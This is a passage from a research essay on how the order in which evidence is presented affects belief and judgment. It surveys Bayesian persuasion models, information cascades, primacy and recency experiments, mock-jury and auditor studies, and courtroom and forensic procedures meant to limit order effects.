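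Work on sequential disclosure comes closer. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, lets the sender run a second investigation after seeing the result of the first. If the receiver's rule is divisible in Cripps's sense, the extra stage makes no difference to what the sender can achieve. Kobayashi then examines a common description of human error, due to the economist David Grether:

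new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If α is below 1, the receiver gives too little weight to its prior beliefs, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In the prosecutor's problem, a second stage helps the sender if α is below 1 and hurts it if α is above 1, whatever the value of β.

That theorem is about timing, but the same formula also shows what reordering can do. Each later update raises an item's contribution to the power α, so item i of n enters the final odds with the exponent β × α^(n − i). This produces a recency effect if α is below 1, a primacy effect if α is above 1, and no order effect if α equals 1. With α = 0.8, β = 1 and even starting odds, five items with a likelihood ratio of 3 and five with a ratio of 1/3 leave the receiver at about 12:1 in favor or 12:1 against, depending on which five come last, while a Bayesian would end at even odds.

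Azrieli and Das allow any finite number of stages and find that the sender gains in several standard settings. In one of their examples, the receiver is a halfway learner who starts at 50 percent, and the sender wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible. A single disclosure always leaves the average belief at 50 percent. The sender can do better by proving the truth once and then, only if it is favorable, proving it again. An unfavorable truth leaves the belief at 25 percent, and a favorable one raises it to 75 and then 87.5 percent, for an average of 56.25. Better plans raise the average to at least 63.5 percent, but no plan can raise it above 75.

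An order-only manipulator cannot do this, since it requires repeating evidence and deciding when to stop. In Kobayashi's numerical example, a prosecutor who splits an investigation into two particular stages does worse against a halfway judge, because each round pulls the judge back toward the earlier belief. This suggests that the freedom to repeat evidence and choose when to stop matters a lot. In these papers, only Azrieli and Das's comparison of two signals in both orders isolates the effect of order. They also note that a sender who can design how signals overlap can lead a receiver who treats all signals as independent, like the earlier newspaper reader, to almost any belief.

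### When the chosen order is itself evidence

A Bayesian who knows that somebody chose the order should ask why they chose this one. If H is the hypothesis, the answer enters the calculation as one more likelihood ratio:

final odds = odds given the items × P(this order | items, H) / P(this order | items, not-H)

If the manipulator knows nothing about H beyond what the items show, the ratio is 1 and the order is uninformative, however the manipulator chooses it. The order matters when the manipulator knows more. Suppose that lawyers who know their alibi witness is honest call that witness first 80 percent of the time, and lawyers who know the witness is lying do so 40 percent of the time. A juror who knows these figures should double the odds that the witness is honest if the witness comes first and divide them by three otherwise. Once lawyers with lying witnesses realize this, they will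 call them first just as often as the other lawyers do, and the order will become uninformative.

This reasoning applies to a receiver who has all the items, processes them correctly and understands how the manipulator chooses the order. The receiver's possible final beliefs average out to the belief that the items alone support, so the manipulator cannot push them in a chosen direction on average. A receiver who misjudges how the manipulator chooses can be pushed that way. For example, a juror convinced that lawyers hide weak witnesses at the end will underrate an honest witness who testified late because of illness.

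Suspicion is also of little use to a learner whose problem is how it processes the items. A fixed-fraction learner that knows the ones came last can correct for this only if it has kept a record of the items, in which case it could have averaged them. Rabin and Schrag's agent does not suspect that it misreads signals. But an outsider who knows about the bias can learn a lot from the order of the agent's impressions. Suppose that signals are right 75 percent of the time, q is 1/2, and the agent has perceived three signals for A and two for B. The agent's odds on A are 3:1 whatever the order. If the three impressions of A came first, some of them are probably misreadings, and the outsider's odds on A are only 0.65:1, so B is more likely. If the two impressions of B came first, the agent reached A against its bias, and the outsider's odds on A are about 6.4:1.

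A receiver who may not have all the evidence faces a harder problem. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a Bayesian who does not know how many experiments the sender could run, and so cannot tell whether the sender is holding results back. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as one who commits to a plan in advance. This result is about selecting evidence, and it would apply to a manipulator who orders the evidence so that some of it arrives after the decision.

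### Choosing who speaks first

Order can even lead a group of Bayesians astray if each sees the others' decisions but not the evidence behind them. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described such information cascades in 1992. For example, ten committee members might vote aloud in turn on whether a plan is good. Each starts out thinking the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and has a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time. Each votes for whichever seems more likely, and follows the private impression if the evidence is balanced.

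The first two members' votes reveal their impressions. If both vote yes, a third member with an unfavorable impression has two favorable impressions to weigh against one unfavorable one. The odds are 7:3 that the plan is good, so this member votes yes too. Since the third member would have voted yes with either impression, the fourth learns nothing from that vote. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. In a large group with a random speaking order, the votes settle on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time.

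A chair who knows everyone's impression can do much better than chance. Suppose only two members have a favorable impression and eight have an unfavorable one. Together, the ten impressions put the odds at about 161:1 against the plan. The committee still approves it unanimously if the two supporters speak first, and rejects it unanimously if two opponents do. This does not contradict the order-invariance of Bayes' rule, because the members never hold the same evidence. If they announced their impressions instead of their votes, the speaking order would not affect their final beliefs.

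The members can also defend themselves by taking the chair's motives into account. Suppose they know that the chair puts two supporters first whenever there are at least two, and leaves the rest of the order to chance. Two opening yes votes then show only that the committee contains at least two supporters. A third member with an unfavorable impression would consider that almost certain if the plan is good, but also about 80 percent likely if it is bad. This member therefore puts the probability that the plan is good at about 35 percent and votes no.

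## When do people give more weight to early evidence, and when to late evidence?

The best order for a manipulator to present evidence in depends on how the learner updates, and the rule people follow is not known. Psychologists have found both primacy effects, where people give more weight to early evidence, and recency effects, where they give more weight to late evidence, sometimes in very similar tasks.

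In the best-known primacy experiment, from 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch read 34 people a list of adjectives describing someone: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the list in reverse order. Everyone then wrote a sketch of the person. Most of the first group described an able person whose shortcomings did not overshadow his merits, while most of the second described a "problem" person whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. The first group tended to see "impulsive" and "critical" as good qualities, and the second group tended to see them as bad ones.

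Asch also read the list to 24 new people in both orders, beginning with the order that put the unfavorable traits first. Fourteen said that their impression changed, and some of the other ten said they had waited for the whole list before forming one. The result was less clear for another pair of lists, in which the only really dubious word, "evasive", came either first or last. Some people who heard it last left it out of their impression, while others said it overturned everything they had thought.

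Dennis and Ahn write in *Primacy in causal strength judgments* that later experiments with trait lists point the same way as Asch's. But these experiments have no correct answer to compare participants' impressions with. Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme avoided this problem in 1967 by using colored chips. Participants watched a series of draws and estimated the probability that the chips came from a particular one of two urns. The first 30 draws favored one urn and the next 30 favored the other equally strongly, so Bayes' rule gives even odds after 60 draws. Participants still tended to favor the urn that the early draws had supported.

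In similar tasks, at least three other groups of experimenters found primacy between 1967 and 1977, but DuCharme did not find it in 1970, and several others found that people gave extra weight to the latest draws. These results may not conflict, because early and late draws can both outweigh the ones in the middle. The usual experiment compares a sequence with one whose halves are swapped, so it shows only which effect is stronger.

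### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of when each effect should occur. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from a current belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it for each item:

new belief = old belief + w × (value of the item − reference point)

When people test a hypothesis, the reference point is 0, and items have values from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Hogarth and Einhorn call this evaluation. The weight w depends on the current belief:

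w = α × old belief, for a negative item

w = β × (1 − old belief), for a positive item

The numbers α and β, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. A stronger belief loses more to bad news and gains less from good news. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

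Suppose a person with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) starts at 0.5 and receives one item worth +0.5 and one worth −0.5. If the positive item comes first, its weight is 0.5, so the belief rises by 0.25 to 0.75. The negative item then has a weight of 0.75 and lowers the belief by 0.375, to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises by 0.375 to 0.625, so in both orders the person ends up on the side of the later item.

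The distance between the two results is always α × β × the size of the positive item × the size of the negative item, so here it is 0.25 whatever the starting belief. Two items on the same side produce no order effect. Each negative item, for instance, multiplies the belief by a fixed number below one, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With full sensitivity, an item worth +0.2 moves the belief a fifth of the way to 1, and one worth −0.2 moves it a fifth of the way to 0. This is how the fixed-fraction learner described earlier updates, so a manipulator who sorts a long series of items could in principle push such a person to almost any belief.

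Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish evaluation from estimation, in which people judge a quantity, such as how likable somebody is. In estimation, people compare each new piece of evidence with their current belief, and the rule for updating that belief becomes a kind of running average.

The formula describes step-by-step judgment. If people give only an end-of-sequence judgment, they may instead combine the items first and adjust once:

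final belief = initial belief + w × (combined value of the items − reference point)

Primacy arises because someone with no initial opinion uses the first item as the starting point. Suppose four traits have likability values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a person starts from the first and moves halfway toward the average of the other three. The result is 0.63 in this order and 0.37 in the reverse order.

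Combining items in this way requires holding them all in mind. When they are complex, such as paragraphs of testimony, the model assumes that people adjust their belief after each one even if nobody asks them to. In long series (roughly 17 items or more), each new item is a small part of what people have already processed and they respond to it less, so the model predicts a shift toward primacy. For evaluation, the predictions are as follows:

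| Evidence | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Mixed, short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| All on one side, short series, simple items | No order effect | Primacy |
| All on one side, short series, complex items | No order effect | No order effect |
| Long series | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

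### How the predictions fared

The best-supported prediction is that people give more weight to late evidence (recency) when the evidence is short and mixed and they update their judgment step by step. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) found this effect, which was larger when the two items of evidence differed more in value. It persisted even after training designed to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence.

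Asking for repeated judgments has a similar effect on children. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, tested 80 children, mostly around six or nine years old. The children turned over four cards, each with a gold star or a black dot, to judge how good a child in a story had been all year or how much treasure lay hidden in a city. When they gave a judgment after every card, the last card strongly influenced them, especially the younger ones. When they judged only at the end, they showed no recency effect. The psychologist Steven Glautier found a larger change in judgments of cause and effect, where asking for judgments during the sequence turned primacy into strong recency.

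The model also predicts primacy when people judge simple items once, at the end. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports strong primacy in two experiments where people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average. The result is useful because a number, unlike Asch's adjectives, has a clear meaning of its own.

The prediction about evidence that all points the same way was less accurate. Tubbs and colleagues found that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on the difference in value between the two items, whether or not they pointed the same way. A running average would produce this pattern. If a fixed-fraction learner with fraction k receives two items, swapping them changes its final belief by k² times the difference between their values, even if both are favorable. So the participants may have been estimating when, according to the model, they should have been evaluating.

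That explanation would reconcile the model with the evidence, but it also makes the model harder to test. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* has the same problem with a task in which people inflate a balloon in steps and risk bursting it. Participants could have processed their experience step by step or at the end of the sequence, and they might have switched between the two. If an experimenter can't tell beforehand which version of the model applies, almost any order effect will fit one of them.

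Results for long series are inconsistent. Dennis and Ahn showed 17 students the records of 40 patients, which listed whether each patient had eaten an exotic plant and whether they had a physical reaction. In one half of the records the plant mostly seemed to cause the reaction, in the other half it mostly seemed to prevent it, and overall there was no relationship. On a scale from −100 (strongly inhibits) to 100 (strongly causes), the average rating was 17 when the causal half came first and −3 when the preventive half did. The students gave more weight to early evidence (primacy), as predicted, but the sample was small.

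In a 2025 study by Rottman and Zhang, 186 participants learned from 24 episodes whether a fictitious medicine caused a side effect. The medicine had a strong effect in one half of the episodes and none in the other. Each participant did the task twice, once with the episodes seconds apart and once with one episode per day on a smartphone. In the quick version, none of the five summary judgments showed an order effect. In the 24-day version, four of the five showed recency effects of a third to a half of a standard deviation. The judgments showed no sign of primacy in either version. Participants had to predict the outcome of each episode before seeing it, which perhaps made the task more like step-by-step judgment. The difference between the quick and slow versions was not statistically reliable in the main analysis, so it is too early to conclude that spreading evidence over weeks causes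 recency.

A manipulator who controls only the order of the evidence is safest putting the favorable item last when people react to each item in a short, mixed series. Even then, the advantage may not last. Schlottmann points to studies of adults in which the recency effect was often short-lived, while a more stable opinion reflecting all the items gradually formed alongside it. The last position therefore helps most if the decision follows immediately. If the items are simple and people make a single judgment at the end, the favorable item probably belongs first. For a long series, the experiments offer little guidance on where to put it.

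### Why early evidence can win

Asch thought that people formed an impression from the first adjectives and interpreted the later ones to fit it. In another of his experiments, two groups suggested synonyms for "strong" in two descriptions. After "kind, wise, honest, calm" they offered words such as "fearless" and "helpful", and after "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm" they offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". This shows that the meaning of a trait can depend on the traits listed with it, but it is not an order effect, because the two groups had different evidence.

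Asch also split his original list in two and told 52 people that each half described a different person. When he then told them that both halves described one person, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression. Only 9 of 24 people who had heard all six words together reported any difficulty. The later words seem to have taken on a different meaning when people heard them separately.

The simplest rival explanation is that people pay less attention as a list goes on. Norman Anderson and Stephen Hubert tested this in 1963 by telling some participants that they would also have to recall the adjectives. The primacy effect then disappeared, which suggests that fading attention explains much of the effect for trait lists. It explains less when people judge cause and effect. In a second experiment, with 62 students, Dennis and Ahn offered some participants a reward for accuracy and concluded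 that fatigue was unlikely to cause primacy. They also point out that attention may fade because people have already formed an opinion, in which case it is a result of the first impression and not a separate explanation.

A better way to separate the explanations is to ask people what they think of each item as it arrives. If attention fades, later items should seem less important, whether they are favorable or unfavorable. If people look for coherence, they should see later items as more favorable to whatever they already prefer. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found the second pattern in three experiments. Participants evaluating a single option, such as a product they might buy, rated its later attributes more favorably if they had started with a good impression of it.

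Bond and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment that comes close to manipulating people through order alone. Kurt Carlson, Margaret Meloy and Edward Russo gave people a series of facts about two brands, ordered so that one brand or the other looked better at first. About 70 percent of participants chose the brand that had looked better early on. The experimenters traced this to participants' distorted ratings of the later facts.

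Colored chips leave much less room for interpretation, but people can misjudge them too. In a 1967 experiment by Gordon Pitz and colleagues, many participants did not lower their confidence after seeing a single chip that counted against their favored hypothesis, and some became more confident. Rabin and Schrag's biased agent, who misreads contrary signals as supporting ones, behaves similarly. But of three more recent economics experiments that tested whether people respond more strongly to signals that support their current belief, one found that they do and two found no difference.

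Perhaps people don't like to retreat from an answer they have given. Pitz tested this in 1969 and found that the bias appeared when participants could see their previous estimate while making the next one. It almost vanished when he hid the previous estimate or asked for a judgment only at the end. In a different experiment that year, final estimates were practically the same whether people answered throughout or only at the end. If Pitz is right, repeated questioning can strengthen the influence of first impressions, whereas in Glautier's experiments it strengthened the influence of the latest evidence. The visible record of the earlier answer may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have directly compared the two procedures.

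Memory explains these order effects less well than one might expect, because the items people remember best are not always the ones that most influence their judgments. Anderson and Hubert found that people recalled the last adjectives best even when the first ones influenced their impressions most. In the quick version of Rottman and Zhang's task, participants remembered the first episode better than later ones but gave it no extra weight in their judgments.

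Working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, seems to affect whether people give more weight to early or late evidence. Rottman and Zhang cite earlier studies of causal judgments in which people with better working memory gave slightly more weight to early evidence, and burdening working memory led people to give more weight to late evidence. One interpretation is that holding on to an initial hypothesis and comparing later evidence with it takes effort, and that when people can't make the effort, they fall back on a running estimate that favors the latest evidence.

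### Why late evidence can win

Schlottmann's results count against the obvious explanation of recency, which is that people forget the early evidence. The children saw the same cards whether they judged throughout or only at the end. If they had simply forgotten the early cards, recency should have appeared in both cases, but it did not.

Base-rate neglect, the underweighting of prior beliefs, is a more promising idea. Grether's formula expresses it as a power α below 1 (not the α of the belief-adjustment model). Economists' estimates of α across eight papers ranged from 0.51 to 1.88, with a weighted average of about 0.88. If α is 0.88, the first of ten equally strong items has about a third as much influence on the final odds as the last.

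*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022) tested how the order of evidence affects people's beliefs. In two online studies, participants saw a sequence of colored beads drawn from a hidden box and estimated which of two boxes the beads came from. Some sequences had more of the beads that pointed to the true box near the beginning, and others had more near the end. People gave more weight to recent beads and to beads that contradicted what they believed. Overreacting or underreacting equally to every bead would not produce this pattern.

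Underweighting old beliefs might be sensible when the world changes. In a classification task, people's recency effects grew when experimenters made the correct answer likely to repeat from one trial to the next, and shrank when they made it likely to alternate. This is good evidence that people adjust recency to their surroundings, but it does not show that they do so deliberately, or that they can stop favoring recent evidence when it concerns a fixed fact.

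Rottman and Zhang's results suggest that people can't always stop giving more weight to recent evidence. Participants noticed that the medicine's effect had changed, which gave them a reason to favor recent evidence. But in the slow version of the experiment, the recency effect was strongest when they judged the average over all 24 days, and it was not statistically significant when they predicted the next day's outcome. If they had favored recent evidence on purpose, the effect should have been strongest for the prediction and absent for the average.

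In 2011, Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a more unusual explanation, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory but doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Their model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space, and each possible answer or piece of evidence as a line, plane or larger region through the origin. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on that answer's region. When the person accepts a piece of evidence, the model replaces the arrow with its shadow on the region for that evidence and stretches it back to length 1.

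Order matters because casting a shadow on one region and then on another can give a different result from the reverse order. In a two-dimensional drawing of this, the horizontal axis stands for "the hypothesis is true" and the vertical axis for "it is false". Evidence A is a line at 30 degrees to the horizontal, and evidence B is a line at 60 degrees. After A and then B, the arrow lies along B's line, and the probability that the hypothesis is true is the squared cosine of 60 degrees, or 25 percent. After B and then A, it is 75 percent. In this simple version, the last item removes the effect of the earlier one, like the hiker's second glimpse under Jeffrey's rule. Trueblood and Busemeyer use four dimensions, so earlier evidence can still affect the result.

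In the quantum model, order effects arise when people have to change perspective between items, for example from a prosecutor's view of a case to a defense lawyer's. If people can consider all the evidence from one perspective, the model reduces to ordinary probability and order makes no difference. Trueblood and Busemeyer reported that the model fit mock jurors' judgments better than the belief-adjustment model did. But the angles between perspectives are estimated from the same judgments, so a good fit is only modest evidence that people think this way. A sharper test would vary people's starting beliefs. In the belief-adjustment model, swapping the order of one positive and one negative item has the same effect whatever the starting belief, whereas in the four-dimensional quantum model the effect generally depends on it.

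## Does the order of evidence change verdicts, and which procedures prevent it?

The order of evidence often changes how guilty mock jurors think a defendant is, usually because the latest evidence has more influence. It changes their verdicts less consistently. In *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021), 407 law students read about the murder of a taxi driver, then four items of evidence about a suspect: an eyewitness, a hair, shoeprints and security-camera footage. Some students read the two incriminating items first, and others read the two exonerating items first. Students who read the incriminating items last rated the suspect's guilt about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale (0.42 standard deviations), although the researchers had expected first impressions to persist. These students were not reliably more likely to convict.

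One reason may be that a change of opinion alters a verdict only if it crosses the juror's threshold for conviction. A juror who needs to be 90 percent sure will acquit whether they are 42 or 52 percent sure. Yes-or-no answers also make small effects hard to detect. If about a third of students convict, an experiment with 70 students per group, roughly the size used here, will miss a true difference of ten percentage points about three times out of four. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect on verdicts.

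*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) found a clearer effect. Mock jurors judged an employee accused of stealing from the company safe, and could view each item of evidence only once. In the first experiment, 221 participants saw either the incriminating evidence first and the exonerating evidence later, or a more even mixture throughout. Those who saw the exonerating evidence late gave a lower probability of guilt. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, 32 percent of them convicted, compared with 40 percent of the other group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The second experiment, with 332 participants, added a group that saw the exonerating evidence first. This group convicted nearly twice as often as the group that saw it last.

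Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, used a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose murder conviction the Court of Appeal overturned in 2003. Each side had four items of evidence. About half of the 159 participants gave a judgment after every item, and the rest did so after each side's complete set. Only those who judged item by item showed a recency effect, in both their probability judgments and their verdicts. In a second experiment, 95 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a block, and order made no reliable difference.

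| Experiment | Average guilt rating, incriminating evidence last | Average guilt rating, exonerating evidence last | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maegherman and colleagues | 53% | 42% | No reliable difference |
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment, one judgment at the end | 69% | 54% | 55% against 28% |
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment, provisional verdict halfway | 64% | 53% | 58% against 33% |
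| Qiao and Lagnado, judgment after every item | 67% | 48% | More when incriminating evidence came last |
| Qiao and Lagnado, first side by item, second side as a block | 61% | 55% | No reliable difference |

The average participant in the theft case was far too doubtful of guilt in every order, so order was not the only source of error. By a Bayesian calculation, the evidence made guilt more than 99.9 percent probable.

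### Judges, lawyers and auditors

Professional experience may weaken the effect of order, but it doesn't seem to remove it. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. They read summaries of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and rated the suspects' guilt from 1 to 10. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the ratings were higher when the incriminating half came last, by 21 points among lay people, 14 among judges, 12 among prosecutors and 8 among attorneys.

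These differences between the groups were not statistically reliable, and the samples of prosecutors and attorneys were small, so it is unclear whether legal training helps. The researchers also didn't ask for verdicts. The legal professionals came from the first author's network, and all participants read the cases unsupervised, usually at home. Psychology students also showed a recency effect in a supervised repeat of the study.

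Auditors face a similar task when they decide whether a statement in a company's accounts is correct. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all favorable or all unfavorable. With mixed evidence, one experiment found recency only among auditors who judged after each piece of evidence, while another also found it among those who judged only at the end. The results broadly fit the belief-adjustment model, but they concern auditors' beliefs about particular statements rather than their final opinions on a set of accounts.

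### Why the studies disagree

Asking for repeated judgments explains only some of the disagreement. Engel and colleagues found strong recency in people who judged only once, at the end, whereas Qiao and Lagnado found none in people who judged after each side's complete set. How people saw the evidence may also matter. Engel's participants saw the items in sequence and could not return to them. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, those who showed no order effect saw each side's four items together, which may have made it easier to weigh them as a whole. But the Polish participants had printed booklets they could have reread, and they still showed recency.

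Background information can also change the effect of order. José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson found in 1998 that people who judged guilt after each witness showed recency with or without background information. Maegherman and colleagues report that people who judged only at the end showed recency when they had background information and primacy when they did not.

An experiment's finding about the effect of order can depend on whether it measures how people evaluate each item or their overall judgment. In a 2016 study by Steve Charman and colleagues, early evidence influenced how participants evaluated later evidence. For example, someone who has just read that DNA incriminates a suspect may find the suspect's alibi less believable. But the last item had the most influence on participants' overall assessment of guilt.

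Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, and used the answers to calculate what Bayes' rule implied. Participants who answered item by item gave judgments close to these predictions, even though as a group they showed a recency effect. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, so participants may have judged the strength of the items differently depending on when they saw them, or small departures from the rule may have accumulated over eight updates.

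Many experiments compare only prosecution-first with defense-first, but the order within each side's case can matter too. In a 1988 experiment that Maegherman and colleagues describe, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie arranged the same evidence either as a story or in the order in which witnesses gave it. Most participants convicted when the prosecution's evidence formed a story, and most acquitted when the defense's evidence did. So a lawyer who cannot choose which side speaks last may still gain from arranging witnesses so that their testimony follows the order of events.

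### How much mock cases resemble trials

In most of these experiments, participants receive one side's evidence, then the other's, and decide immediately. In a trial, the sides question each other's witnesses and reply to each other's arguments. In the Dutch proceedings that Maegherman and colleagues describe, the prosecutor presents the charge, the defense pleads, the prosecutor and then the defense respond, and the suspect speaks last. A single judge may then decide immediately, while a panel deliberates and usually announces its judgment two weeks later.

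In the Maastricht experiment, two groups saw incriminating and exonerating items alternately. The researchers combined these groups in their main comparisons and found no reliable difference from the two groups that saw all of one side's evidence before the other's. But the separate averages suggest that alternation did not eliminate the influence of the last item. Students who finished with an incriminating item gave an average guilt rating of 55, compared with 43 for those who finished with an exonerating one. This gap is as large as the one between the two groups that saw the evidence one side at a time.

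According to Maegherman and colleagues, earlier research associates longer gaps between items of evidence with more recency, and a longer gap between the last item and the decision with less. A long trial with a delayed judgment could therefore both increase and reduce the effect. Jurors also deliberate as a group, whereas participants in the experiments in the table decided alone. For these reasons, the difference of 25 to 27 percentage points in Engel's second experiment may not carry over to real verdicts.

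The parties to a trial can also do more than a manipulator who controls only the order of evidence. Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that prosecutors sometimes hold evidence back as a tactic and reveal it later. Even if all of it eventually reaches the court, the defence may have less time to answer it, which helps the prosecution apart from any order effect on the judge.

### The order of whole cases

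Other research examines whether deciding one case affects the next. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants. In one, 199 people played a judge asked to let a hospital patient end his life on the premises so that his organs could go to others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62 percent of those who decided his case first granted the request, compared with 39 percent of those who had just decided the same request from a patient with depression. Most participants disapproved of the request in the depression case, whether it came first or second.

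Another of the studies found a shift in the opposite direction. Participants judged shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. They found the sailors' defense less reasonable if they had first judged a more sympathetic version, in which the crew drew lots and the victim accepted the result. The defense's average rating fell from 52 to 36 out of 100, and convictions rose from 71 to 82 percent, although the rise was not quite statistically significant. So people do not simply try to make their second decision match their first.

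This differs from an order effect in the evidence about one defendant. Someone who decides the multiple sclerosis case first has not yet read about the depression case, so the two groups decide with different information. Because courts often follow earlier decisions, a campaign group that can choose which of two test cases to bring first might still influence the rule that later courts apply. The position of a case in a longer series may matter too. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2022) found that high-stakes legal decisions became more lenient later in the sequence, especially among experienced decision-makers.

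### Waiting until the end

Researchers have tested whether postponing judgment helps, with mixed results. Qiao and Lagnado's first experiment suggests that it does. Wojciechowski and colleagues provide some support, because participants who rated guilt after the first half of a case then moved their final rating further toward the second half, as the quantum model of judgment predicts. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* also describes an experiment in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones.

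By contrast, Engel and colleagues found that asking for an interim judgment made no reliable difference to the order effect. Halfway through their second experiment, they asked some participants which verdict they were leaning toward. Of those who had seen only incriminating evidence, 61 percent leaned toward conviction, compared with 12 percent of those who had seen only exonerating evidence. By the end, the group that saw the exonerating evidence first gave the higher probability of guilt. Perhaps a single non-binding answer has less influence than a numerical rating or a judgment after every item, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

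Waiting until the end to ask for a verdict doesn't always remove the effect either, and a court can't stop jurors from forming opinions before then. Recency was at least as strong among Engel's participants who answered only at the end. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein in which incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came late, even though the jurors had been told to withhold judgment until they had heard everything.

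### Giving the defense the last word

Legal systems differ on who speaks last. In US federal trials, the prosecution closes, the defense responds, and the prosecution may then rebut. In Germany, the defendant has the last word, and if the prosecution answers the defense lawyer's closing speech, the defense lawyer may speak again. In England, the defendant may also make final representations before the verdict.

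Engel and colleagues argue for the German approach, in which the defense speaks last, because they found that later evidence had more influence and because a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal. This approach would make the remaining order effect favor the defendant rather than eliminate it, and it would prevent either party from choosing who speaks last. The experiments support it only indirectly, since they changed the order of the evidence rather than the order of closing speeches after a full trial.

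Speaking last seems to matter less when the decision is how long a sentence should be. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file that included the sentences requested by the prosecution and the defense. When the prosecution asked for 153 months and the defense for 75, the average sentence was 102.9 months if the prosecution spoke first and 102.6 if the defense did. But each extra month requested added about 0.3 months to the sentence if the prosecution requested it and about 0.4 if the defense did.

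The students could turn back to the first request, much as a German judge can consult notes. Imhoff and Nickolaus also found that sentences varied more when the two requests were further apart, which suggests that some students followed the prosecution and others the defense. The study is good evidence against a large order effect when a judge can see two numbers side by side, but weak evidence about jurors who hear a long closing speech and then decide whether the defendant is guilty.

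### Warning the decision-maker

Warnings have some experimental support, but it concerns primacy. In a 1968 article that Temple Law School summarizes, the legal scholar Lawson described a study in which warning people not to let a first impression persuade them too much somewhat reduced its influence. Such a warning might be useless, or even harmful, when jurors already give too much weight to the latest evidence. General training may not solve the problem either, since recency persisted after training in the experiments by Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues described earlier.

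A warning against recency would also need to tell jurors how much to correct their opinion, and nobody can measure that for a particular juror and trial. The students in Maegherman and colleagues' study did not rate the last items as more important than the earlier ones, so they were probably unaware that the order had influenced them.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories

A fingerprint examiner who looks at a suspect's clear print first may see an ambiguous smudge in the crime-scene print as a matching detail. In linear sequential unmasking, a forensic procedure meant to prevent this, the examiner analyzes the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. In *Biased and Biasing*, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror recommends starting with the evidence itself, then considering more objective and less suggestive information before the rest. For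 instance, a detective should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony.

The FBI moved toward such an approach partly because it had wrongly matched the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review found that the error came partly from circular reasoning, in which Mayfield's known print influenced how examiners read the unclear one.

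Good evidence shows that suggestive information can change examiners' conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. But experiments like the one on confessions and alibis test the effect of extra information, so they do not measure how many errors a laboratory avoids by giving examiners the same information in a different order.

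The simpler remedy for a confession is never to tell the examiner about it, and some laboratories already restrict information that is irrelevant to the task. Sequential unmasking is more useful for information that the examiner must eventually see, such as the suspect's print. The recommendation to delay showing such information is based mainly on reasoning from the evidence of bias, rather than on the experiments described here.

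Critics reply that context can make forensic decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a mathematical analysis by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. This supports withholding irrelevant context but doesn't settle when examiners should receive relevant context. Whichever side is right, writing down the first analysis also lets a reviewer see whether the examiner changed the description of the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's.

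## Why does the order of training data change what a neural network learns?

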